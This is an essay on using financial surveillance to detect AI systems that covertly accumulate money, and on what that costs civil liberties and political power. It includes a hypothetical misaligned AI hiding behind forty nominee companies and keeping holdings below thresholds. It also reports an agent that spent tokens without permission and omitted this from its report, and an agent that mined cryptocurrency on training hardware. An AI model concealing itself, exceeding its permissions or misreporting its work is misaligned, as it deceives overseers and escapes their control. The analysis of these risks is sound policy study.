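# Financial surveillance against covert AI accumulation: its costs to civil liberties and its risks of concentrated power

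## The problem and the terms needed to judge it

Financial surveillance is the routine collection of records of payments, trades, accounts or company ownership by or for the state, without suspicion of the person recorded. Governments built most of it to catch money launderers, tax evaders, financiers of terrorism and market manipulators. Some researchers and central-bank staff now propose using it to watch and limit the money that AI systems handle as well. But finding an AI system that hides behind accounts that look human requires examining a great many accounts that belong to real people. A government or a small group with that ability could use it for other ends.

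A hypothetical case shows the difficulty such a search would face. A firm deploys an AI system to manage investments, and the system is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Over three years it sets up forty small companies. Each has a human nominee director, recruited online by the system, who believes the instructions come from a publicity-shy investor. Each company has ordinary bank and brokerage accounts, pays its taxes and holds about $3 million, too little to draw attention. But each has put $2 million into the same listed maker of data-centre cooling equipment, which has a market value of $250 million. Each company therefore owns 0.8% of the shares, and the forty together own 32%. No bank, broker or registry deals with more than two or three of the forty.

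In covert AI accumulation, an AI system gathers money, assets or control of companies while hiding that an AI is behind them. The publicly known incidents are far smaller than this scenario, but together they include several of its parts.

Access to accounts is the easiest part of covert accumulation. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) lists several commercial products that already let AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) buy things for consumers through existing payment networks and bank accounts. In October 2026, Mills reported for Axios in *Scoop* (2026) that agents no bank had vetted were reaching accounts at large US banks. According to EconoTimes' *Axios Reports AI Agents Reached U.S. Bank Accounts, Sometimes Beyond Instructions* (2026), customers had mostly handed over their login details, though some agents appeared to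 go beyond their users' instructions. An agent that logs in with a customer's password may look to the bank much like the customer.

Nominees are harder to find, but a prototype of a market for them exists. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes RentAHuman, a website where AI agents post jobs for people, such as taking a photograph or attending a meeting in person. The people who take the jobs may not know the larger purpose of the work. Krook also reports that the site discloses little about how it operates or is funded, and that some users call it a scam, so it is better evidence that such a market can be built than that a working one exists.

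The most useful case of concealment comes from OpenAI. Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* that on June 26, 2026, an internal research model was assigned to get a crypto trading app running on a test version of the Ethereum network. It had no funded wallet and no permission to spend tokens. After failing to get free ones, it wrote a script that checked 362 wallet addresses linked to publicly known recovery phrases (strings of words that can work as passwords), found a wallet with enough tokens and used them to pay the fees. It left the spending out of its final report, and OpenAI discovered it only three months later, on September 25, in an audit of earlier runs. This was not accumulation, because the tokens had almost no value and the model was trying to finish its assigned job, but the model did spend tokens without permission and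 fail to report it. OpenAI found the spending in its own logs, and bank records would not have helped. Another experimental agent, ROME, used processors meant for its training to mine cryptocurrency without being instructed to, according to Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment*.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) gives the general reason to expect accumulation on a larger scale. Money, energy and above all computing power will help an AI agent achieve whatever goal it has, and an AI with no computing power cannot run at all. This argument about incentives does not show how likely an AI system is to have long-term goals that conflict with its users' goals, or to be able to hide them for three years.

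### Four kinds of record

Banks and brokers know who holds an account because know-your-customer rules require them to identify their customers. According to Arbel and colleagues, these rules are meant to tie transactions to identifiable persons so that investigators can detect laundering and fraud. In the invented case, every such check succeeds, since the directors exist and their passports are genuine. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of AI agents in commerce, points out that these rules assume a human account holder, and that criminals could launder money through chains of agents that obscure the beneficial owner, the natural person who ultimately owns or controls a company. The forty companies pose a worse problem, because they may have no such person.

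Some governments keep registers of who owns companies, but the US federal government has just stopped collecting this information from American companies. The U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) announced the final rule on August 11. US companies and US persons no longer have to report beneficial owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that collects financial firms' reports. FinCEN will also delete what US persons had already filed. Foreign companies registered to do business in the country must still report their foreign owners. The rule took effect on August 14 (Resnikoff, Barganz and colleagues, 2026, *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*). Banks and a handful of states still have their own ownership requirements (Jean-Newman, 2026, *FinCEN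 Permanently Ends BOI Reporting for U.S. Companies*). If the forty companies are American, their ownership details are now spread across their banks and perhaps a few state offices.

Records of who paid whom are more concentrated. In *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Denton names the main holders: clearing banks, card networks, the messaging systems that banks use to send payment instructions, and exchanges. The law already requires them to monitor and restrict illegal flows. In the United States, FinCEN receives some of these records, mainly through currency transaction reports, which cover cash transactions above a threshold (normally $10,000), and suspicious activity reports, which firms file in confidence when a transaction looks wrong. A $4,000 bank transfer between two of the forty companies, labelled as rent,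 would not necessarily trigger either report.

Brokers know the market positions of customers whose shares they hold. The Consolidated Audit Trail, a database covering the whole US market, records every order and trade in listed shares and options. It links each customer's trades through a code and does not store the customer's name. An analyst could estimate a position by adding up the trades under one code. A position split among forty companies would appear under forty codes, each with an unremarkable 0.8%.

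So the pattern is visible only when someone joins the records and sees that the same source of funds paid all forty directors and that all forty companies bought the same shares. This need to join records is the strongest reason for monitoring widely, and it is also the source of the danger. Denton borrows two terms from the political scientists Farrell and Newman, who study how global networks come to depend on a few central institutions. Whoever controls such an institution can observe what passes through it (the "panopticon" effect) and can block it (the "chokepoint" effect). Denton counts this in favour of using the payment system to govern AI agents, but the same powers could be used on anyone else who makes payments through it.

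### A cost to persons and a cost to the political system

People who object to financial surveillance often call the whole of its cost "privacy". There are two costs, and they can come apart.

The harm to civil liberties falls on individuals. Payment records reveal clinic bills, union subscriptions and monthly gifts to a mosque, and people who know they are being watched may stop joining or giving. Surveillance also puts innocent people under suspicion, and their number grows with the number of people watched. If software screens 200 million account holders and wrongly flags only one in a thousand, it flags 200,000 innocent people. Even if it also finds all forty nominees, only about one flagged person in 5,000 is a nominee, and most of the nominees knew nothing. Some of the 200,000 may lose their accounts, because closing an account can cost a bank less than investigating it.

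Power concentration means that one person, group or agency gains control that courts, elections and rivals can no longer check. Software that can uncover hidden links among forty companies can also uncover who funds an opposition party, or which lender a newspaper depends on. If the software can also block payments, whoever controls it can cut those people off in the week before a vote. This would damage the political system and harm even citizens whose own records nobody opened, since they too would lose a working opposition.

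A more accurate surveillance system wrongs fewer innocent people, but it is also better at finding political opponents. The number of people affected is also a misleading guide to whether an incident concentrates power. Freezing the accounts of thirty party organisers could decide an election, whereas a leak of ten million people's bank statements harms all of them and may help no faction. A right of appeal is very useful to a customer whose bank made a mistake, but of little use against a government that appoints the people who hear the appeals.

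Repurposing usually links the harm to civil liberties with the risk of concentrated power. It means using data or powers for a purpose other than the one that justified them. If a government assembled a file to find AI systems, the file would remain after the next election, along with the staff and software to search it.

### From collection to freezing

A person can reasonably accept some parts of a financial surveillance programme and reject others, so it helps to know which part is in dispute. Collection means a bank or public body records information and keeps it. Access means an official, or an employee of a private operator, can look at it. Analysis means linking, scoring or searching the records to draw conclusions about people. Freezing means blocking a payment or an account. In the example of the forty companies, a bank copies a director's passport (collection), an investigator opens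 the file (access), software detects that forty directors draw pay from one source (analysis), and a court or an agency stops the money (freezing). European data-protection law also treats these parts separately. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which advises EU lawmakers on personal data, says in its quick guide to necessity and proportionality that collection, storage, use and disclosure each limit the right to data protection, with no exception for data that officials merely store (EDPS 2020).

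The collection of data can be much broader than the police's access to it, as one robbery case shows. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), Google logged a phone's location about every two minutes if its user had switched on a service called Location History. After a man robbed a Virginia credit union in 2019, police obtained a warrant for data on phones near the scene. Google first gave them data without names on 19 users, then fuller data on nine, still without names, and finally the identities of three. Throughout, Google kept the complete location histories on its servers. Judges were still divided over such warrants when Google moved the data onto users' own devices in July 2025, and Google now says that it can no longer answer them as a result.

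### The two legal tests

American disputes are mostly about access. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. Judges first decide whether a search occurred, which usually depends on whether officials intruded on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. If so, they decide whether the search was reasonable. In a criminal investigation, a reasonable search generally requires a warrant from a neutral magistrate, who must find probable cause (good grounds to expect evidence of a crime) and specify the scope of the search (particularity).

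In *Chatrie*, the U.S. Supreme Court settled the first stage for phone location data, ruling that acquiring even two hours of it is a search, partly because short monitoring can reveal a person's political, religious and family associations. It sent the case back to the lower court to decide whether the warrant was adequate. The Court described location data as different in kind from bank records, although a bank statement arguably reveals just as much about associations. It also left in place the third-party doctrine, under which a person generally has no Fourth Amendment protection for information given to a bank. For most financial records, then, the inquiry ends at the first stage, and courts don't reach the question of probable cause.

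EU law starts earlier, with the statute that orders the collection. Article 7 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects private and family life, Article 8 protects personal data, and Article 52(1) sets the conditions for limiting either. The EDPS's *Guidance for co-legislators on key elements of legislative proposals* (2025) explains how to apply them. A limit needs a clear and precise law, must leave the essence of the right intact and must serve an aim of general interest. Then comes proportionality, which has three parts:

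- **Suitability:** the measure can achieve its aim. The EDPS remarks that this is very often not hard to show.
- **Strict necessity:** no measure that intrudes less would reasonably work just as well.
- **Balance:** the aim is important enough to justify how serious the interference is.

A law that made every bank send every payment to a central file, so that software could search it for covert AI accumulation, would probably count as suitable. It would struggle to meet the test of strict necessity, because its defenders would have to explain why audits of AI developers' own logs, which revealed the wallet incident, could not do the job as well. They would have an answer for an AI system running outside any developer's control, but a weaker one for other systems. For the balancing test, the EDPS lists what makes an interference serious: how sensitive the data are, how many people have access,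 whether the data allow precise conclusions about private lives, whether the people concerned are unaware, and how large the scale is. A file of all payments would be a serious interference by most of these criteria.

Both tests start from an individual's rights. Judges also consider power. The U.S. Supreme Court worried about a "virtual panopticon" in the government's hands, and EU judges demand safeguards against abuse. But neither test directly measures how much a tool strengthens whoever governs, so a programme could pass both and still greatly concentrate power.

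### Comparing real programmes

Existing programmes of financial surveillance differ in age, purpose and country, so a fair comparison has to ask the same questions about each. What did the programme collect, and on whom? Who could see it? Which abuses have been shown, and which have critics only feared? What constrained the programme, whether a court, a legislature, a shortage of money or limited technology?

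Abuse of financial surveillance can be hard to detect because firms file suspicious activity reports without telling the customer, so a person harmed by a report may never find out. A lack of known abuses is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it would be for a public register, but secrecy does not turn a feared abuse into a proven one. Covert AI accumulation is similarly hard to judge, because the known incidents are small and a successful case would go unnoticed. Anyone who dismisses either danger because no one has proved a case should be ready to dismiss the other on the same ground.

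## Proposals to monitor the money of AI agents

People are starting to make ordinary payments through AI agents they use openly, and most proposals to monitor agents' money start with these agents. In September 2026 OpenAI launched Dots, personal agents that work in the background on jobs such as finding a cheaper internet plan, and in November it gave them a way to pay. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), an agent can pay with the user's American Express, Mastercard or Visa card without seeing the card details, but the user must pass a security check for every purchase. Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that the user reviews the items, sees the total, picks the card and approves with something like a fingerprint scan. OpenAI expects to let users delegate more of this over time, though some retailers ban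 agents from their sites. On December 2 OpenAI extended the wallet to eligible US subscribers on its cheaper Plus plan, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI向全球ChatGPT Plus用户推送智能体Dots，支持自动盯降价与授权付款* (2026). With permission, a Dot can also log in to websites with passwords from the user's password manager.

In OpenAI's wallet, a person still approves each payment. *Agentic Payments* (2026), an article by Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, describes how that could change. At low autonomy, the user sets the amount and the means of payment, and the agent only starts the transfer. At high autonomy, the agent chooses the means, timing and route, and pays without asking again as long as it stays within a mandate such as a spending cap. The Bundesbank finds that such payments have a small market share so far and are mostly at an early stage. Berchem's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* quotes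 a mid-2026 speech by a deputy governor of the Bank of England, who thought it unrealistic to rely on a human to check everything an agent does.

### Payment networks as a control point

In a September 2025 post, Denton, who works in the Bank of England's payments operations division, made the case for governing agents through payments. The views are Denton's own, not the Bank's. Denton writes that governments have tried to govern AI by controlling computing power because advanced chips are easy to detect and count, sellers can refuse to supply them, and few companies make them. But chip controls mostly affect how models are trained. A trained model can become much more capable later, when someone connects it to tools, and Denton suggests that money may be a crucial tool. An agent that can pay can hire people, rent computers to run copies of itself, or buy advertising.

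Denton then argues that financial activity has the same four useful properties as computing power:

- **Quantifiable:** every payment has an amount, so a rule can set a limit.
- **Concentrated:** most payments pass through a small number of banks, card networks and messaging systems.
- **Detectable:** those institutions can see the payments they process.
- **Excludable:** they can refuse to process them.

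An AI system may run on many machines in several countries, with no single place to shut it down. Withdrawing its access to payments could therefore serve as a "kill switch", and a regulator could restore the access later if the fears proved exaggerated.

Denton relies on the theory in *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019), which explains why global networks tend to grow around a few hubs. Newcomers connect to whoever already has many connections, and a service becomes more valuable as more people use it. Once most banks use SWIFT to send each other payment instructions, a rival has to persuade many of them to switch at about the same time. A state with authority over such a hub can use it to watch its users (the panopticon effect) or to block them (the chokepoint effect).

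A state can use a network to watch or block others only if it has both a central position in the network and domestic institutions that can give the hub orders. According to Farrell and Newman, the United States and its allies could both watch and block through financial messaging. On the internet, the United States could watch on its own, but it had no institutions for ordering companies to cut other countries off.

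Farrell and Newman were explaining how states coerce adversaries through hubs that businesses had built to save money. A later government could likewise use a payment control aimed at AI for political ends, even if nobody designed it for that. The point about domestic institutions also suggests a safeguard. A law could let an agency see agents' payments without letting it block them, or let it block a payment that a bank reports without seeing the rest of the bank's records.

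### How a separate tier for agents would work

Denton proposes a two-tier financial system, which would leave people's control over their own finances as it is and put limits on agents. It might use five tools:

- compulsory registration of wallets that agents control;
- closer management of the interfaces (APIs) through which software reaches financial services;
- limits on what an agent's wallet may buy, or on the number and value of its payments;
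- a system for flagging unusual payments by agents and passing them to someone for review;
- powers, prepared in advance, to deny service to agents in a high-risk situation.

Registration and flagging mainly let an authority monitor AI agents' finances, while caps and denial of service let it block their transactions. Denton does not settle who should hold these powers. A consumer regulator might keep the register, a central bank might hold the emergency powers, and industry bodies might set the interface standards, or one new authority might do everything. This choice probably matters more for the risk of concentrated power than any of the five tools, because a single authority would hold both the list of wallets and the power to block them. Denton does not discuss how a government could abuse the system.

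Each tool also requires a way to know which payments come from agents. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), whose work Denton draws on, describe several in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*. Identity binding means checking the identity of a person or company and linking it to an agent. An intermediary could keep the link private and disclose it only when there is a legal reason. An agent ID is a unique identifier for one running copy of an agent, and it could link helpers to the agent that created them. An agent channel is a separate route into a service for agents, which a payments company could close during an incident without interrupting service to its human customers.

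Researchers and companies are building parts of this. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) presents a prototype for "user-code binding", which ties an agent's exact program code to an operator who has passed a biometric check, so that nobody can substitute other code unnoticed. The payments industry usually calls such checks "know your agent", after the know-your-customer rules. Visa and Mastercard have released products for managing agent risk and are working with Ant International on a shared protocol (Adams, *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce*, 2026). *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly, 2026) describes pilots by Visa, J.P. Morgan's Kinexys unit and two business-payment firms. Hong Kong is also starting to test ways to identify agents that act for bank customers (PYMNTS, *Hong Kong Tests ‘Know Your Agent’ Controls in Payment Workflows*, 2026).

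Regulators are moving in the same direction, most visibly in Britain. In October 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) announced plans for a framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution (PYMNTS, *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance*, 2026). In November it published guidance for firms. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that the FCA is mainly concerned about agents that go beyond giving information to move money, arrange loans or make investment decisions. The Bank of England's deputy governor raised the possibility of market-wide kill switches that would stop trading if faulty AI models caused a crash. But *AI Identity* (2026) found that no jurisdiction had settled who is liable for an autonomous agent's actions, and that no technical standard covered delegation from beginning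 to end.

Two other proposals differ sharply in whom they would watch. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025), at the London School of Economics, published a plan for supervisors to connect their own AI directly to banks' AI and to record which AI systems each part of a bank uses. The plan would monitor banks and collect little information about their customers. The Atlantic Council's *Agentic AI opens the door to weaponizing financial systems* is about hostile states. It calls for "know-your-model" checks and a Financial AI Fusion Cell, built mainly from the US Treasury's sanctions and intelligence offices, the Defense Department's AI office and divisions of the FBI. The Federal Reserve and the market regulators would attend as observers, without a vote, to protect their independence. The article offers little evidence for the threat (the details of its main incident are confidential), and its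 design would put security agencies in charge of information about financial AI.

The two-tier system can work for agents that their users declare. A bank that knows a wallet belongs to an agent can cap it, watch it and close it, and a customer who never uses an agent loses nothing. But the money in the agent tier still belongs to people. If millions of households let agents do their shopping, the register of agent wallets will record their medicine purchases and donations too, and an order denying service to agents will stop their grocery shopping. An agent's records may also reveal more than a bank statement, which lists what a customer bought but doesn't usually give the reason. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard, summarising a list of building blocks for agentic finance, includes data on what the agent is trying to achieve, for whom and why.

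Caps may also discourage people from declaring their agents. Chan and colleagues suggest encouraging agents to use their own route into a service by setting strict rate limits on the human route and looser ones on the agent route. Denton's limits would instead make the agent route less convenient. Customers who already give agents their bank passwords would then have another reason to continue, and their agents would stay in the human tier.

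### From hidden agents to everyone's accounts

A misaligned AI system that hides behind human nominees presents a different problem, because its accounts would never enter the agent tier. The argument that finding it requires monitoring everyone has five steps:

1. The controls on agents apply only to accounts that someone has declared, or that a bank has recognised, as run by an agent.
2. An AI system that is hiding declares nothing. It uses accounts in the names of real people, or of companies with real directors.
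3. Those accounts pass the identity checks, so banks treat them as human.
4. To find them, someone has to judge accounts in the human tier by their behaviour: who pays whom, when and for what.
5. Nobody knows in advance which accounts to judge. The search must therefore cover all of them, or a group chosen by some rule that the AI system might learn and avoid.

Denton points out that most hiring and buying still involves the regulated financial system, so authorities can watch the exchanges where people turn cryptocurrency, the best-known hiding place, into ordinary money. Denton adds that even decentralised networks tend to develop hubs. This is a reasonable reply about cryptocurrency, but it does not help with the forty companies in the previous section's invented case, which use ordinary bank accounts. Their payments pass through the hubs every day, and the hubs could block them at once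 if anyone knew which payments to block.

A better reply is Denton's argument that enforcement does not have to be perfect, as long as it puts enough friction in the way of unwanted behaviour. Recruiting forty nominees costs money, and any of them might become suspicious and talk. This standard makes sense for money laundering, because a launderer who gets through does limited damage and the police can try again next year. But covert AI accumulation is frightening mainly because a single success might be impossible to reverse. People who expect that will want near-complete detection, and the five steps therefore push them towards monitoring everybody. Those who expect many small, clumsy attempts can accept a system that catches some of them.

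Step 4 is hard because the human tier already contains many harmless agents. Chan and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that agents had difficulty with websites built for people but might soon manage them, and that the usual tests for telling people from software, such as picture puzzles, were unreliable. Since then, agents have accessed accounts at large US banks using customers' passwords. A detector that flagged any account operated by software would therefore flag a blind customer whose software assistant pays the bills, along with thousands of people who use agents to avoid filling in forms. It would need to find accounts where no human decides what the money is for. A single login does not reveal that, and a year of payments might not either.

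### Three narrower searches

Someone who accepts the five steps could still narrow the search by examining only large holdings. This would exclude most people and leave mainly companies and the rich, who can afford lawyers. But an AI system can split its money. In the invented case each company holds about $3 million, so a $10 million threshold would miss all forty, although together they hold $120 million. A threshold on combined holdings would catch them, but only after someone had worked out that the holdings belong together. *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2023) quotes Goodhart's law, an economist's warning that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once authorities use it for control. A published threshold is vulnerable to this because anyone hiding money can keep each holding below it.

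A second approach would ignore amounts and search only for links between accounts, such as a shared source of funds. This is much closer to the pattern that reveals the forty companies. It could also limit what analysts read, since software could find links without showing anyone what a payment was for. But it would not limit collection in the same way, because a search for unknown links has to process everybody's payments. The links are also sensitive, since they can expose a union's members or a party's donors. And some have innocent explanations. Forty employees who draw their pay from one company and buy its shares through a staff savings plan look rather like forty nominees. Leaving the records at each bank might reduce the danger of a central file, but it would not help distinguish those employees from nominees.

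The third option, monitoring only purchases of computing power, intrudes least on ordinary people. Few of them rent large amounts of computing capacity, and an invoice for processor time reveals little about anyone's religion or health. An AI system cannot run without computing power, and Denton's four properties fit chips at least as well as payments. A rule that made large cloud companies identify their customers and report unusual purchases might catch an AI system that was renting machines to copy itself.

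It would miss the system in the invented case, which doesn't need to rent computing power because it runs on the servers of the investment firm that deployed it, at the firm's expense. It would also miss a system that used hardware without paying, as the experimental agent ROME did when it mined cryptocurrency. A patient system could also have its nominee companies buy computing power in modest amounts, as thousands of other small businesses do.

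Each search narrower than universal monitoring would miss some kinds of hidden AI system but intrude on fewer people. Universal monitoring is needed only if the aim is to find any hidden system, however it behaves. If a government mainly fears systems that copy themselves, it could address much of that concern by monitoring large purchases of computing power, without examining household bank records.

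### How many flags would be right

In a hypothetical country with 300 million accounts, AI systems secretly run 1,000. The government searches every account with software that is very good by ordinary standards. It flags 99% of the AI-run accounts and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others. Investigators would receive a list of 990 AI-run accounts and about 300,000 accounts that no AI system secretly runs.

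The share of flags that are right is the number of correct flags divided by the number of all flags. If *N* is the number of accounts, *n* the number that are secretly AI-run, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate, that share is

*dn* / (*dn* + *f*(*N* − *n*)).

With the numbers above it is 990 / 300,989, or about one in 300. Raising detection to a perfect 100% would add only ten correct flags and hardly change the result. Lowering the false-positive rate has a much larger effect:

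| False-positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 990 | about 300,000 | about 1 in 300 |
| 0.01% | 990 | about 30,000 | about 1 in 31 |
| 0.001% | 990 | about 3,000 | about 1 in 4 |

Cutting wrong flags tenfold therefore spares about 270,000 account holders from being wrongly flagged, but still leaves about thirty wrong flags for every right one. For half of the flags to be right, the software could wrongly flag only about one in 300,000 innocent accounts.

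Defenders of screening can fairly answer that nobody should treat a flag as proof. A second check with the same error rates, applied only to the flagged accounts, would leave about 980 correct flags and 300 false ones, so roughly three flags in four would be right. But this holds only if the two checks make their mistakes independently. Both would probably wrongly flag the members of a staff savings plan, since both would see the same payments. And if the second check is a human investigator who spends ten hours on each file, 300,000 flags would take three million hours of work, and officials would read the private finances of 300,000 people who have done nothing wrong.

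The 99% figure would also be hard to establish. Engineers measure a detection rate by running their software on cases where they already know the answer, and there are no confirmed cases of covert AI accumulation. The government in the example could not know how many hidden systems it had missed. Danielsson and Uthemann describe a similar problem in financial supervision. They find that AI generally helps with routine matters such as fraud, where data are plentiful and mistakes do little harm, but does much worse at anticipating financial crises, which strike a typical rich country about one year in 43 and differ each time. They expect that monitoring the whole system for signs of a crisis would produce a very large number of alerts, mostly false, and that society might find such monitoring unacceptable. They are writing about crises, not hidden owners, but covert accumulation is also rare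 and has no settled pattern.

The effect of wrongly flagging someone would depend on what the bank or the agency did next. Suppose the software flags a nurse who does paid surveys for an online company in the evenings, puts the money into a single stock, and lets an AI assistant handle her bills. If her bank files a suspicious activity report, she won't hear of it, and the report may stay in a government database for years. If the bank blocks her account while it investigates, her rent payment will fail.

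She would also find it unusually hard to clear her name. A passport, which can settle an ordinary case of mistaken identity, would not help her, because the suspicion is that she is a real person acting for a machine, perhaps without knowing it. She would have to show that her decisions are her own, which could mean handing over her messages with the survey company and explaining who gave her the idea of buying the stock.

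A long list of mostly false alarms would be useful to a government that wanted to harm its opponents. Investigators who can handle only a few thousand of 300,000 files must choose which ones to open. If a newspaper's accountant is on the list, an official can have that file opened first and truthfully say that the software flagged it.

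## US bank reporting and the third-party doctrine

American banks send the government millions of reports a year about their customers, as the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 requires. The Supreme Court has allowed this for half a century. Anyone who wanted to search American accounts for a hidden AI system would probably start with this reporting system and the court rulings that permit it.

### How the reporting works

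Most of what banks record stays with them. For a wire transfer of $3,000 or more, a bank must record the sender and intended recipient and pass those details to the next bank. It keeps the record for five years, and investigators who want it must request it from the bank. The $4,000 "rent" payment between two of the forty companies would leave a record at their banks but ordinarily not at FinCEN.

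Financial institutions must report large cash transactions to FinCEN even if they suspect no wrongdoing. The GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a study by Congress's audit office, explains that the $10,000 threshold applies to a whole day's transactions, so an institution must add together smaller amounts if it knows they belong to the same person. Each report filed with FinCEN includes the person's name, address and taxpayer number.

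The Treasury set the $10,000 threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. The GAO calculates that an adjusted threshold would have been about $72,880 in 2023, which means that prices had risen by a factor of about 7.29. Working backwards,

$10,000 ÷ 7.288 ≈ $1,372.

By 2023, inflation had reduced the real value of the $10,000 reporting threshold for cash deposits by 86% since 1972, to about $1,372 in 1972 dollars. The rule therefore came to cover much smaller transactions without a vote to extend it. An inflation-adjusted threshold would have cut the number of reports by at least 90% in every year since 2014.

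Suspicious activity reports depend on the bank's judgement. A bank generally files one on a transaction of at least $5,000 if it suspects that the money comes from illegal activity, that the customer is trying to avoid other reports, or that the payment has no apparent lawful purpose. The Act forbids the bank from telling the customer about the report and protects it from lawsuits over what it reports, but FinCEN can fine a bank that reports too little. Banks therefore have good reason to file when in doubt.

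Information can also move between institutions. Under one provision of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, investigators name a suspect and FinCEN asks financial institutions across the country whether they hold an account for that person. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), 1,065 such requests, covering 6,883 subjects, produced 64,259 positive responses from a network of nearly 14,000 institutions. Another provision allows more than 7,200 registered institutions to share information with one another to identify money laundering or terrorist activity. Two banks that each had a few nominees as customers could share information this way, but only if one of the banks already suspected something.

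### Who searches the database

In fiscal year 2025, financial institutions and other filers sent FinCEN 4.8 million suspicious activity reports and 21.5 million currency transaction reports. The total was about 28.7 million, including smaller categories such as reports on foreign accounts. Three quarters of these reports concerned cash at financial institutions, and an AI system buying shares through ordinary accounts would have little need for cash.

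FinCEN's search tool is open to 464 federal, state and local agencies, including police, regulators and national security agencies. Once an agency has signed an agreement with FinCEN that sets out the conditions, its authorised users can search the whole database for official purposes without a warrant.

They ran about 2.5 million searches with this tool in fiscal 2025. Federal agencies with "integrated access" ran another 61.4 million, or 96% of the total. A search may be an automated check of a name, so officials did not necessarily read 61 million files. According to the GAO, nine agencies had agreements in March 2023 to download the data into their own computer systems, where they can combine it with other records. The agencies must keep their own access logs. FinCEN, which is responsible for the database, does not track what happens to the data in those systems, so it has little direct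 view of most of the database's use.

FinCEN's control over access has also been weak. FedScoop's *Treasury watchdog finds poor data practices in financial crimes unit* describes an audit by the Treasury's inspector general, which found that FinCEN had given users from 11 agencies access without the required agreements. One banking regulator had bulk access for more than a decade without a written agreement, until FinCEN turned it off in 2022. One of FinCEN's lists showed 13 agencies with bulk access and another showed 14, but the auditors found only 11. These are failures of administration, and the article reports no case of anyone using the records against an opponent, but an agency that does not know who has access would have trouble noticing such misuse.

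### From *Shultz* to the Right to Financial Privacy Act

The Supreme Court first ruled on the Act in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), after a bankers' group, a bank, several customers and the American Civil Liberties Union sued to block it. The Court upheld the record-keeping rules by six votes to three. It reasoned that a bank that merely stores records gives the government nothing, and that officials would still need legal process to obtain the records. The Court also held that the government could reasonably make banks report domestic cash transactions, because the banks were parties to them. It did not decide whether those reports violated the customers' rights, because none of the customers had shown that they made transactions large enough to be reported.

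Two of the six votes came from Justice Powell and Justice Blackmun, who joined Powell's concurrence. Powell accepted the Treasury's rules as written, with their high threshold for domestic reports, but he thought a significant extension would raise difficult constitutional questions because "financial transactions can reveal much about a person's activities, associations, and beliefs". He also worried that officials could get the reports without going to a judge. Inflation has since greatly extended the kind of reporting he accepted, but so gradually that no single change brought those questions before the Court.

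Powell himself then wrote the opinion that did most to weaken the customers' position, *United States v. Miller* (1976). Federal agents investigating an illegal whiskey distillery in Georgia had used subpoenas to get a suspect's cheques, deposit slips and statements from two banks. The suspect argued that the subpoenas were defective. The Court held that this did not matter because he had no Fourth Amendment interest in the papers. They were the banks' business records, and he had voluntarily given the banks the information in them. The Court reasoned that a depositor takes the risk that the bank will pass information on to the government, even if the depositor shared it for a limited purpose, and this reasoning is the core of the third-party doctrine.

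*Miller* also had a limit that later discussions often omit. Powell noted that the agents had used narrowly directed subpoenas, and that the case did not involve a wide-ranging inquiry into people's intimate affairs at officials' discretion. A program that examined everybody's payments would be much closer to such an inquiry than to the search for the distiller's cheques.

Congress responded to *Miller* with the Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978, which restored some of the protection the decision had denied. A federal agency that wants a customer's bank records must generally get the customer's consent or use a warrant, subpoena, summons or formal written request. Unless the agency has a warrant, the customer usually receives notice first and has a short time to object in court.

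The Act has large gaps, however. It does not cover records that a bank must report under another federal law, so it does not protect the contents of currency transaction reports or suspicious activity reports. It has exceptions for grand juries, bank supervisors and intelligence investigations, and it allows a bank to volunteer basic details of a suspected crime. It restricts only federal agencies, and it protects only individuals and partnerships of up to five people. The forty companies therefore could not invoke it, and neither could a newspaper, a union or a charity organised as a corporation.

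### Whether *Carpenter* changes the answer

The best argument against applying *Miller* to mass monitoring comes from *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). The FBI had obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's phone location records from his phone company without a warrant. The Court ruled five to four that this was a search, even though a third party held the records. It reasoned that the records were unusually revealing, that they covered the past as well as the present, and that people could hardly avoid creating them, since phones generate them automatically and almost everyone needs a phone.

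Much of this reasoning fits bank records, which can be just as revealing. Investigators can consult a bank's old records after they become interested in someone, and living without an account is about as hard as living without a phone. Justice Kennedy made a similar comparison in dissent, but he argued that because the government can get financial records without a warrant, it should be able to get location records without one too.

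The majority nevertheless said that it was leaving *Miller* in place, as the Court did again in *Chatrie*. There is some basis for distinguishing location data from bank records, because a customer decides to make each payment and the bank has to know about it to carry it out, whereas a phone reports its location while its owner is doing something else. The distinction is less convincing when software combines years of payments to infer what no single bank could know. The Supreme Court has not ruled on a program like that.

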